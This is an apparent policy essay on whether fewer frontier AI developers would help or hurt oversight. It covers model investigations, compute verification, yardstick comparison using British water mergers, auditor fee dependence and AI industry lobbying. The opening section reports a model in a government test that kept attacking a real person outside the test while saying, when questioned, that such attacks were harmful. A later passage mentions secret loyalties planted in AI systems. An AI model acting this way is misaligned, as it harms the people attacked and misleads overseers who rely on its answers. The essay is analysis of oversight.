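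They could therefore run experiments, which METR could not do with the main model at OpenAI. They recreated the incident in a simulation and gave Mythos 5 increasing amounts of evidence that its target was a real person outside the test. As the evidence grew, the model was more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and against the rules. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with 16 pieces of evidence, so an overseer who had only questioned the model would have been reassured. The researchers also built 100 other simulated scenarios and tested eight recent models in them to find out how common the behaviour was.

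AISI could not establish why Mythos 5 behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but checking this would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. Even a government institute with weeks of access to a model can therefore lack the information needed to explain its behaviour.

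AISI was also investigating its own mistake. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic published this separate analysis on the same day as AISI's report. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

METR's role in both cases shows how widely one evaluator can work in a small industry. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with AISI and advises the European AI Office. Lessons from one developer can help METR assess the next, but an auditor with so few possible clients may find it harder to criticize any of them.

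All this access depended on the companies' consent. OpenAI chose its investigators and set their questions, and AISI negotiated with Anthropic over who could read what. Neither case is good evidence of how much a developer would reveal to a regulator that could fine it or suspend its models.

### Checking a limit on training

A verifier of an international agreement could rely even less on goodwill, because a state that broke the agreement would try to hide it. If governments agreed to limit frontier training, one simple option would be to cap the computing power used to train any one model. The verifier would then need to know where the large computing sites were and what their chips were being used for.

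Suppose inspectors can visit ten sites in any three months, and a forbidden training run takes three months. If the world has ten large sites, inspectors can visit all of them during the run. If it has 100, a run at a single site has only a 10 per cent chance of a visit. A cheating developer could split the run among ten of the 100 sites. Inspectors would then have a 67 per cent chance of visiting at least one of the ten, but each would contain only a small part of the run, which inspectors might not recognise.

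This calculation depends on the number of sites, which may not change when developers merge, because the merged company can keep all its data centres. Competing developers can also rent space in the same data centre. Having fewer developers helps in other ways, because fewer companies have to declare their training plans and inspectors have fewer training methods to learn before they can tell a forbidden training run from chips answering customers' questions. However, a government that ran all its frontier development as a single project would need to silence only one organisation to hide a forbidden run.

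Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. This would help a verifier less if better methods let developers train dangerous models with a fraction of today's computing power, because many smaller sites would then be big enough. A verifier would also face the problems that Ball and Ramakrishnan found with counting compute. They expected American states to disagree about what counts as training, and rival governments would have much stronger reasons to disagree.

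### What close oversight of a few companies can miss

An overseer may watch only a handful of developers because it has no power over the others. American inspectors can visit OpenAI's offices, but they can't require Alibaba to let them in. A foreign company can avoid European rules by staying out of the European market.

Suppose, for illustration, that American developers do 70 per cent of the world's frontier work and mergers reduce their number from six to three. In the hours model, the chance of detecting a given problem at an American developer rises from 39 to 78 per cent. If only American overseers are looking, the chance of detecting a problem anywhere in the world rises only from 27 to 55 per cent. If the mergers also slowed American work so much that its share fell to 50 per cent, the worldwide chance would be 39 per cent, and most of the gain would be lost.

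Open-weight models are harder still to oversee. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. Suspending the developer after that doesn't take the model out of use. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that entity-based regulation may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread this way, and say they have no very good answer. They think strict rules on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty, and doubt that such rules would work without close international cooperation. They would rather see heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. Close oversight of the leading developers could help by giving early warning, provided evaluators are free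 to warn those at risk. If an evaluator finds in January that a leading model can break into hospital computers, hospitals may have until the summer to secure them before an open-weight model can do the same.

Some of the most capable systems never reach the public. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI hadn't intended to release, and the company didn't learn of the breach until about a week after it happened. Rules that take effect when a company releases a model would apply to such a system too late or not at all. Amodei's proposed government veto applies to deployment, and the EU's duties depend largely on a company putting a model on the market. California goes somewhat further by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Entity-based regulation would cover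 internal systems from the start, because its duties don't depend on a release.

METR has already tested a voluntary version of such checks. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. Because there are so few developers, a single exercise covered four of the five leading American ones, with only xAI not taking part.

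## What overseers lose when there are few companies to compare

METR's exercise with four developers also had the advantage of letting METR compare them. An overseer who has seen only one developer may not know whether a weak safeguard is the company's fault or the best that anyone can do. The company's engineers probably know, but they have reasons to blame the technology. Economists call this gap in knowledge an information asymmetry. Comparing similar companies is an easy way to narrow it, but every merger between them leaves one fewer to compare.

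### How yardstick comparison works

A local monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if its regulator lets it charge whatever covers them. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed basing each company's price on the costs of identical companies. This method, called yardstick comparison, works even if the companies never compete for customers.

Suppose bus companies A, B and C serve three similar towns. A and B each spend £2 per passenger, and C spends £2.60. The regulator sets each company's fare at the average cost of the other two. C may charge only £2, so it loses 60 pence on every passenger until it cuts its costs. C can't raise its fare by wasting money, because the fare doesn't depend on C's own costs. If the regulator averaged all three companies instead, C's fare would be £2.20, and its passengers would pay a third of the extra 60 pence.

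In Shleifer's model, every company then cuts its costs as far as is worthwhile for society. The regulator only needs to see what each bus company spends, and doesn't need to know how to run one.

An AI overseer could use the same method for safety, for example by giving every developer's agents the same 10,000 test tasks and counting their unauthorised actions. If five developers average 20 and the sixth has 45, the sixth can't plausibly argue that 45 is the best the technology allows.

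Real companies differ, and Shleifer extended the method to cover differences that a regulator can observe. A bus company in a hilly town, for example, could get an allowance for fuel. But each adjustment requires data from more companies. With six companies, a statistical model that adjusted for five differences would fit every result perfectly, leaving the regulator no unexplained differences to compare.

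### The cost of losing a company

Every measured result includes some luck. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of that luck, meaning its typical size, and suppose that one company's luck is independent of another's. The benchmark for each company is the average of the other *N* − 1, so its standard error is

*σ*/√(*N* − 1)

The table also gives the chance of spotting a company whose true performance is 2*σ* worse than its rivals', if the overseer accepts a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing an ordinary company.

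| Companies | Standard error of the benchmark | Chance of spotting the bad company |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30*σ* | 61% |
| 6 | 0.45*σ* | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50*σ* | 56% |
| 3 | 0.71*σ* | 50% |
| 2 | 1.00*σ* | 41% |
| 1 | No benchmark | No comparison |

Going from six companies to three raises the benchmark's error by 58 per cent, but the chance of spotting the bad company falls only from 57 to 50 per cent. Most of the uncertainty comes from luck in that company's own result, which doesn't depend on the number of rivals. In the hours model, the same change doubled the chance of detecting a problem, from 39 to 78 per cent. So if a lower chance of spotting the bad company were all that overseers lost, it would be a weak argument against going from six developers to three.

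The table understates how much an overseer loses when there are few companies, because it assumes that the overseer already knows *σ*. A new overseer would have to estimate it from the same few companies. With six companies, a result would then count as unusual at the 5 per cent level only if it were worse than the rivals' average by at least 2.3 times their standard deviation. With three companies, it would have to be worse by 7.7 times, because two rivals are too few to give a good estimate of how much results normally vary. With two companies, the overseer can see a difference but can't tell whether it is unusual. Repeating the tests over several years would help if the tests stayed comparable.

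An overseer also sees less of what is possible when there are fewer companies. If companies' true performance varies at random, the best of six will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations better than a typical company, the best of three about 0.8 and the best of two about 0.6.

Comparisons can also fail when companies perform badly together. If every developer cuts its safety testing by half, each still looks normal beside the others. Suppose each company has an independent 70 per cent chance of going along with an understanding to make such cuts. The chance that all of them join is 12 per cent with six companies, 34 per cent with three and 49 per cent with two. Fewer companies can also more easily watch each other for signs that one is breaking the understanding. The large AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate on safety, and they could use the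 same meetings to agree on a low standard or a high one.

Companies can share a fault without colluding. If they all use similar training methods and their models learn to behave well only during tests, every company's scores will improve and comparing them won't expose the problem.

### British water mergers

Water regulation in England and Wales has for decades relied on comparing companies. The government privatised the industry in 1989, and households still can't choose their supplier. The regulator, Ofwat, sets price limits every five years, partly by comparing what companies spend and how well they perform on matters such as leaks and supply interruptions.

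Because Ofwat depends on these comparisons, water companies have their own merger law. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews British mergers. It must open an in-depth inquiry into a merger of two water companies unless the companies are too small, the merger is unlikely to harm Ofwat's ability to compare companies, or the benefits to customers outweigh that harm.

Ordinary merger law can miss the harm a merger does to a regulator's ability to compare companies. Pennon, which owns South West Water, bought Bristol Water in June 2021. The CMA cleared the purchase under ordinary merger law that November (*Pennon Group plc / Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited merger inquiry*, 2021). Less than seven weeks later, it decided under water law that the purchase had harmed, or was likely to harm, Ofwat's ability to compare water companies. The CMA (2022) accepted binding promises from Pennon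 instead of opening a full inquiry.

In January 2024 Pennon bought another company, SES Water, which supplies about 750,000 people south of London. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024) explains in more detail how the authority valued the loss of a comparator. The CMA looked separately at Ofwat's cost estimates, efficiency benchmark and service targets, rather than putting a single price on the loss. The published version leaves out most of the monetary figures.

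The merger would cut the number of companies in Ofwat's comparisons from 17 to 16. Ofwat and Pennon's economists agreed that losing one company's data would make the cost models between 0 and 5 per cent less precise. The simple formula gives a similar result, with the standard error of a benchmark rising by about 3 per cent when the number of companies falls from 17 to 16. It would rise by 12 per cent with a fall from six to five, and by 41 per cent with a fall from three to two. The CMA also noted that each further merger can be expected to do more damage than the last.

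Pennon argued that the merger would help. Its economists tested many versions of the efficiency benchmark and found that it became stricter in 80 to 90 per cent of them. Ofwat replied that this resulted from how the benchmark was calculated. The tests set it at the upper quartile, the level that separates the best quarter of companies from the rest. Going from 17 companies to 16 moves that level from the fifth best slightly towards the fourth best, so the standard looks tougher even if no company has improved.

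Ofwat also worried about losing a good example, because SES was among the best companies in several areas of service. Suppose SES's customers lose their supply for an average of 5 minutes a year and Pennon's for 15. If the merged company reports an average of 10, the regulator can no longer see that 5 is possible.

A merger can make the data look more reliable than they are. If two similar companies have very different costs, a statistical model fits them badly, and the regulator has reason to ask why. Once they merge and report an average, the model fits better and the regulator can no longer see the difference. If a careful AI developer merged with a careless one, publishing a single rate of safety incidents could hide the difference between them in the same way.

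The CMA concluded on 3 May 2024 that there was a realistic prospect of harm, and that Pennon hadn't shown benefits large enough to outweigh it. It said it would open an in-depth inquiry unless Pennon offered acceptable promises, and by 14 May it thought Pennon's offer might be enough, according to the CMA's *Pennon / Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK merger inquiry* (2024). Pennon had already conceded that the merger met the test for an inquiry, to reach this stage sooner, so no one fully contested the finding.

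The CMA has treated having one fewer water company to compare as a real drawback, but often a modest one. After an in-depth inquiry into Pennon's 2015 purchase of Bournemouth Water, it found some adverse effects on comparison but judged them too small, even taken together, to amount to the harm the law describes (Ofwat, 2015). The water industry, though, has about three times as many companies as there are leading AI developers.

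The water industry's record also shows how little comparison can achieve alone. *Reforming the water sector* (November 2026), a report by the British Parliament's EFRA Committee, described too many pollution incidents and interruptions to supply, and asked for better verification of the data that companies provide. Comparison can identify the worst company, but the whole group may still perform badly. The government now plans a regulator that would supervise water companies more closely, and the committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026) warns that this could lead to capture.

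### Comparing a company with its past or with a fixed standard

A regulator that oversees only one company can still compare this year's results with last year's. If conditions haven't changed, each past year's results are as useful for comparison as a rival's. This works for routine matters such as how quickly staff install security updates.

Comparing a developer with its own past results works less well when the technology changes. Suppose its agents took 20 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks last year and take 40 this year. The company may have become careless, or all new agents may be harder to control because they work for longer without supervision. Its past results can't show which explanation is right. If its rivals have gone from 20 to 38, most of the increase is common to the industry, but if they are still at 20, the problem is specific to the company. A company that expects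 this year's result to become next year's target also has a reason not to improve too quickly.

In *Prizes and incentives*, the economists Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that paying people for their performance relative to others works better than using individual standards when a lot of uncertainty affects everyone. Relative pay adjusts automatically when the work gets harder for all of them. Frontier AI changes quickly, so this finding favours comparing developers when deciding questions such as how reliable their monitoring ought to be.

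Fixed standards are better than comparisons between companies when the overseer already knows what it wants. It doesn't need a rival's results to check whether a company reported an incident by the legal deadline or let an unvetted employee copy a model. Fixed standards are also better for limiting serious harm. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is dangerous even if every other company's model is more dangerous, but an overseer that only compared companies would wrongly rate it as good.

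An overseer could also compare companies with those in other industries. Pennon said that most of the cost of serving household customers could be compared with costs in other sectors. Ofwat answered that such comparisons were difficult and it had made very little use of them. An AI overseer could compare a developer's computer security with a bank's, but it could not use a bank to judge how the developer supervises AI agents that help train their successors.

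### What rivals and departing staff can reveal

Besides giving an overseer test scores to compare, rival companies can expose malpractice. Forethought gives the example of a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency of an AI system to serve a particular person or group. With fewer independent experts, such a loyalty would probably be easier to install unnoticed.

AI companies have begun to scrutinise each other. In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a published safety report. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models and published the results, including unflattering ones. These cases show that rivals are able and willing to criticise each other. But anyone could see that xAI had published no report, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to the tests, so neither case shows a rival uncovering something a developer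 was trying to hide.

Rivals also offer jobs to people who speak out. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, wrote that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. If each other developer had a 30 per cent chance of offering a known critic a job, independently of the rest, a critic leaving one of six developers would have an 83 per cent chance of at least one offer. That chance would fall to 51 per cent with three developers, 30 per cent with two and zero with one. Universities, evaluators and governments employ AI researchers too, but a critic who wants to keep working on the most advanced systems may need a job at another developer.

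A company can gain more from exposing a rival when fewer competitors share the customers who leave. If a scandal drives away customers and they divide equally among the other companies, each of five rivals gains a fifth of them, while a single rival gains them all. But a single rival also has the most to lose from retaliation, and two companies can more easily agree not to expose each other. Either might also fear that a scandal would bring strict new rules for both. It is unknown which of these effects is stronger among AI developers.

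An overseer should treat competitors' accusations as leads to check, since rivals may exaggerate. Even so, a tip can save an inspector weeks of searching.

### Auditors with few clients

An auditor that earns a large share of its income from one client can't easily afford to lose that client. The international ethics code for accountants (IESBA, 2025) sets a threshold of 15 per cent of fees for a "public interest" client, a category that includes companies listed on a stock exchange. An auditor that serves only six developers, all paying the same, earns 16.7 per cent of its fees from each, which is above that threshold.

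The rule applies to the share of a firm's total fees that comes from one client, including fees for other services. If that share exceeds 15 per cent for two years in a row, the firm must consider whether a review by an outside accountant before it issues its opinion would reduce the threat to its independence, and if so, arrange one. After five such years it must normally resign. For other clients the threshold is 30 per cent for five consecutive years, and there is no automatic duty to resign.

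An auditor that worked only for frontier AI developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each one below 15 per cent of its income. With three, each would provide a third. Adding more auditors makes the problem worse, because three auditors who divide six developers equally depend on each client for half their fees. The simplest remedy is for auditors to take work outside frontier AI. An auditor that earns half its income elsewhere would get only 8.3 per cent from each of six developers, though with three developers the share would be 16.7 per cent, which is again above 15.

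The code allows an auditor who would otherwise have to resign to stay on if there is a compelling public interest and a regulator or professional body agrees. That interest can be a lack of other firms able to do the audit. This already matters in accounting, which has had only four very large firms since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. Few organisations can examine a frontier AI model properly, so auditors in that field might qualify for the exception more often than they have to resign.

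The 15 per cent rule also applies only to audits and reviews of financial statements. An accounting firm that checked a developer's safety claims would fall under a separate part of the code. IESBA's *Revisions to the Fee-related Provisions of the Code* (2021) identifies dependence on one client as a threat there too, but sets no percentage. Evaluators who are not accountants don't have to follow the code.

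The best-known AI evaluators avoid fees from developers. METR is a non-profit that relies on donations, and the British government funds AISI. By the accountants' measure, neither depends on any developer, though METR did accept free AI use for its investigation at OpenAI. Donations can also create conflicts of interest, for example if a large donor owns shares in a developer. The source of the money does matter. In a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them.

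But an evaluator still depends on developers even if they don't pay its fee. Under the code's rules for other kinds of checks, relying on one client for much of a firm's income counts as a threat, even if somebody else pays the bill. An AI evaluator also needs developers to give it access to their models. If one developer stops cooperating after a harsh report, the evaluator loses a sixth of its subjects when there are six developers, but when there are only two it loses half and has no other company to compare with the one that remains.

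## How a small number of companies makes political influence easier

Auditors depend on developers for fees or access, while regulators depend more on politicians, who decide their powers, budgets and leaders. A company that wants friendlier rules can therefore try to influence the politicians, but this costs money. If the company succeeds, its rivals usually benefit too, without having paid.

### Who pays for a rule that helps everyone

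*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that when everyone in a group benefits from something whether or not they helped pay for it, each member would rather let the others pay. Small groups have less trouble with this because each member gets a larger share of the benefit.

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as something politicians supply to industries in return for votes and money. Voters rarely stop this exchange because each voter loses little from any one rule. Stigler's example was a limit on oil imports that cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 a person, too little to make most people study oil policy, but the limit was worth a great deal to the oil companies. They also had a reason to prefer it to a cash subsidy, because they would have had to share a subsidy with any newcomer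 to the business.

Suppose a favourable rule is worth *V* to an industry of *N* equal companies, and getting it passed costs *C*. One company will pay the whole cost by itself if

*V*/*N* > *C*

If the rule is worth $900 million and the campaign costs $100 million, each of six companies would gain $150 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still profit. With twelve companies, each would gain only $75 million, so none would pay for it alone. The break-even point is *V*/*C*, which here is nine companies.

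Even with six companies, the campaign might not happen. The company that pays gains $50 million after costs, while the other five gain $150 million each, so each would prefer that another company pay. If they can't coordinate, then in the standard game-theory solution each company pays with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between paying and waiting. The chance that at least one pays is then 39 per cent with six companies, 81 per cent with three and 95 per cent with two, while a single company always pays.

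Lobbying is hardest when companies have equal market shares. A company with 75 per cent of the market would gain $675 million from the rule and would pay for the campaign however many small rivals it had. The effective number of firms is therefore a better guide than a simple count.

Companies can also share the cost. If twelve companies split it equally and could stop anyone from dropping out, each would pay $8.3 million for a gain of $75 million. A trade association can help by offering paying members something useful, such as training or market data. Stigler mentioned this explanation but noted that nobody had tested it. He also claimed that more concentrated industries can put more money into campaigns for legislation, but called this a plausible conjecture.

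### Why mergers can increase lobbying

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) gives another reason to expect more lobbying when there are fewer companies. For example, a town's only bakery would have more reason to campaign for a ban on bread from outside than each of ten bakeries would. The ten would compete for the extra customers by cutting prices and lose much of the benefit of the ban, while a single bakery would keep it.

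Their model assumes away free riding, so competition alone drives the result. Let *R* be the amount by which a rule raises the price customers are willing to pay for the industry's product. The combined profits of *N* equal companies are

*g*(*A* + *R* − 1)², where *g* = *N*/(*N* + 1)²

Here *A* is the size of the market and 1 is the cost of making each unit. A politician who adopts the rule suffers a loss of *wR*²/2, where *w* measures how much the politician cares about the public interest. The companies have to make up that loss through lobbying. The rule that leaves the largest total after subtracting the loss is

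*R* = 2*g*(*A* − 1)/(*w* − 2*g*)

Cowgill and colleagues work this out in full for two companies merging into one. The same formulas, with *A* = 11 and *w* = 2, give these results for larger numbers of companies.

| Companies | Strength of the rule (*R*) | Total lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

The units are arbitrary, so only relative changes are meaningful. Total lobbying nearly triples when the number of companies falls from six to three, and rises by 36 per cent when it falls from two to one. Most of the proportional increase therefore comes before the industry becomes a monopoly.

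Cowgill and colleagues matched mergers among more than 15,000 US companies from 1999 to 2017 with records of federal lobbying and campaign contributions. They compared the companies' combined spending before each merger with the merged company's spending afterward. For example, if two companies spent $300,000 and $200,000 every six months before merging, and the merged company spent $600,000 every six months, the researchers counted an increase of $100,000.

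The study used two research designs. The first compared the merging companies' combined spending before and after each merger, allowing for revenue, industry trends and the election calendar. Its weakness is that companies choose when to merge, and whatever led them to merge might also have led them to lobby. The second used waves of mergers across the economy. Some companies were more exposed to these waves because of characteristics they already had, so the timing of their mergers had less to do with their own political plans.

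Both designs pointed to more lobbying after mergers. The average increase was $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 per cent of merging companies' normal spending. The increase was larger when the companies were big or in the same industry. Trade associations in the industry also spent more.

The increase lasted, partly because companies rarely close an in-house lobbying team once they have one. Companies with such a team lobbied in 87 per cent of later half-years. A merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, in a sample where only 8 per cent of companies lobbied at the start. The result for campaign contributions was weaker, with a rise of about $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year that was not statistically significant in some versions of the analysis.

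Lobbying spending rose little in the six months before the mergers, which suggests that companies weren't lobbying just to get them approved. The economists also found no sign that merged companies faced more political risk, judging by what executives discussed on calls with investors. The merger itself is therefore a reasonable explanation for the extra lobbying, although neither design can rule out every other cause.

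The evidence is less clear for whole industries. McCarty and Shahshahani (2023), whom Cowgill and colleagues cite, didn't find a strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying spending is.

#### When a merger reduces lobbying

A merger can also end a political fight. Suppose two ferry companies serve an island. The larger one lobbies for a law that reserves the harbour for big boats, and the smaller one lobbies against it. If they merge, neither campaign is needed. Because of this effect, Cowgill and colleagues concluded in an earlier version of their study that a merger could, in theory, lower political spending as well as raise it.

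But lower spending on lobbying doesn't necessarily mean less influence. If each ferry company had spent £10 million, their efforts might have cancelled out. The merged company could spend £2 million on something both owners had always wanted, such as a ban on new ferry operators, and meet no organised opposition.

### When a leader no longer needs protection

Political influence can also change the market. *Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) models two companies that compete year after year and can pay to improve their technology. A self-interested politician can set a minimum technical standard. If only the leading company meets it, the other has to stay out of the market until the politician removes the standard.

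While the companies are equal, no standard can favor one over another. Once one gains a small lead, the politician can use a standard to protect it from competition. The leader then earns a monopolist's profits and passes a fixed share of the gain to the politician. If the leader uses its position to improve its technology further, its lead will be larger the next time the politician sets a standard.

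The loop has a limit, because a company that is far ahead gains little from protection. Suppose the leader would earn $100 million as a monopolist but $60 million against its rival. Protection is worth $40 million, and a politician who takes half gets $20 million. If the leader improves so much that it would earn $120 million as a monopolist and $110 million against its rival, protection is worth only $10 million and the politician gets $5 million. The politician would do better to drop the standard and let the rival catch up, which Callander and colleagues call managed competition.

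The leader anticipates this and stops improving its technology just before the politician would withdraw protection. The market then stays that way, with a protected monopolist and no further progress. In most cases the leader's technology ends up worse than if the politician had promised to protect the leader forever. In another version of the model, a company that is shut out for long enough gives up for good. The politician can then no longer threaten the leader with competition, and the leader starts investing again, but it also becomes a permanent monopolist.

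The AI equivalent would be a licence with requirements that only the richest developer could meet. Current American laws mostly require disclosure and don't exclude anyone. There is also no sign that the leading developers have stopped improving their AI systems in order to keep politicians interested. The theoretical model includes only two companies and leaves out foreign rivals and any safety benefits of the standard, so it can't be used to judge whether a particular licence would be a good idea. But it does give a reason to be suspicious if a leading developer asks for a standard that its closest rival can't meet.

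### Customers as political allies

A company may be able to avoid regulation without giving politicians anything. *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026) argues that a company can choose a technology that gives its customers a reason to vote against regulation. The paper calls this the political hold-up problem. It arises because companies often make irreversible investments before voters decide on the rules.

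Suppose a company is developing a product whose pollution would cost each of 100 voters £10 a year, and 60 of those voters would buy it. Removing the pollution would raise the price by £4 with one design and by £15 with another. If the company chose the first design, everyone would gain from a ban on the pollution, because even the customers would save £10 and pay only £4 more. If it chose the second, each customer would lose £5 from a ban, so the ban would fail by 60 votes to 40, even though it would save the voters £1,000 in total and cost the customers only £900.

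If only 40 of the 100 voters were the company's customers, the other 60 would pass the ban. So the company needs a large market share, but it also has to pass the cost of regulation on to its customers, or they would have no reason to object. It needs a high enough profit margin too, because the design that works best politically may be more expensive to run. A company facing strong competition might not be able to afford it.

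Gratton and Lee's main example is Uber, which built a large base of riders and then called on them to oppose restrictions. "We weaponized our customers," said Mark MacGann, its former head of public policy. Limits on lobbying and donations would do little to curb this kind of influence.

If two AI developers that each served 30 per cent of voters merged, the combined company could serve a majority. So far, though, customers haven't given AI companies much political help. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area, and many of them presumably use AI. The poll only partly tests whether customers will side with AI companies, because blocking one data centre doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot. Disclosure laws also give customers little reason to object, since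 they don't noticeably raise prices. Customers would have more reason to object if a regulator suspended a model they used every day.

### Small businesses can also capture regulators

Many industries with thousands of members have won favourable rules. American car dealers, for example, are mostly local businesses, but many states protect them with laws that stop car makers from selling new cars directly to the public. The car makers are far fewer and much larger, yet they have often failed to get the rules they wanted on direct sales, safety and pollution.

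Small businesses have several advantages in seeking political influence. If ten thousand of them give $1 each, they match the spending of ten companies that give $1,000 each. They also have more owners and employees who vote, spread across many electoral districts. And they may want regulation more, because thousands of small companies need the law to keep prices high, while a few large ones can sometimes do it by a private understanding.

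Some of this evidence comes from Stigler himself. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4 per cent of the oil they used, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and therefore competed with trains. A few railways seem to have prevailed over many truckers there. Across the country, states with more trucks on farms allowed heavier loads, which suggests that large numbers of farmers had influence too.

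Stigler also found that states generally began licensing larger occupations earlier. Licensing keeps out newcomers, so lawyers, doctors and pharmacists stood to gain from it, though each profession had far too many members for any one of them to pay for a campaign alone. His statistical evidence was weak, however, because more than half of the results for individual occupations were not statistically significant. A critique in ProMarket calls his analysis crude and says that two short case studies can't support a general account of regulation.

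These cases show that capture can happen without reducing the number of companies, but reducing it could still do harm. AI developers have much more money than car dealers and far fewer voters, so a merger would strengthen them in politics that depends on money rather than votes, where they are already strong.

Organised opponents can limit an industry's political influence, however many companies it has. Veterinarians sell to livestock farmers, who are easier to organise than the general public, and states with more livestock per rural resident began licensing veterinarians later than other states. AI developers sell to large businesses as well as individuals, so a bank or software company that depends on AI might fight a rule that let developers charge more, even if ordinary users never noticed it.

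### What AI companies spend on lobbying

AI companies have far more at stake than the companies in the collective action example. OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion in September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center. If a rule raised the value of a company that size by 0.1 per cent, the company would gain about $1 billion, and six such companies would gain about $6 billion.

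AI developers, executives and investors gave at least $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, which is a rough guide to the cost of a campaign, *C*. If *V* is $6 billion, the break-even point is 33 companies, so free riding wouldn't stop six or even twelve developers from lobbying. Going from six developers to three could still increase their influence, but mainly because they would compete and disagree less.

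Actual lobbying budgets are much smaller. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that from April to June 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet (Google's owner) $5.3 million, Microsoft about $3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Together, the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists, 31 of whom worked for outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

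Spending on AI lobbying has risen quickly. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026) puts it at a record $130 million in 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which uses its own count, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

Four years before Issue One published its analysis, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. The frontier became more crowded for part of the period since then, so this rise in lobbying is not evidence that having fewer developers leads to more lobbying. The more likely causes are that the companies grew much richer and that lawmakers began writing rules for them. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

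The merger study allows a rough estimate of how much consolidation might add to lobbying. Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $2.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and about $3.2 million in the second. If the two companies merged and their lobbying rose by 15 to 35 per cent, the increase would be $0.9 million to $2 million per half-year. The companies in the study were mostly much smaller, so this is a guess. But even the higher figure is small compared with the industry's political donations.

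The largest known gift came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. The gift would pay for about five years of OpenAI's lobbying at the company's spring 2026 rate of spending, but OpenAI's lobbying figures don't include it.

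The gift fits the idea that someone with a large enough stake will pay alone, but it doesn't show what, if anything, the couple got in return. Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's donations to Trump's side produced clear returns in policy, but a president who already favoured light regulation might have made the same decisions without them. Donors may also want something that benefits only one company, such as a contract. In that case the number of rivals would matter much less, because none of them would benefit from another company's donation.

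### Rival committees in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their backers have also spent money against each other. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Brockman and OpenAI's investors funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. A rival network that supports stricter regulation, Public First, followed a few months later. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic has given millions more to a linked non-profit on the condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections.

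The two networks spent $50.7 million on the party primaries. They spent $21.3 million of it for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), he told The Intercept that the spending had helped draw attention to AI as an issue.

After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races, mostly in safe seats, and its network had reported $34 million in cash. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new companies in Delaware, a practice that a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules.

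In November, the industry's committees lost their biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most of the Republicans they backed were defeated (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anger about data centres contributed to Democratic victories, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). A few wealthy donors evidently can't buy an election when voters care about the subject.

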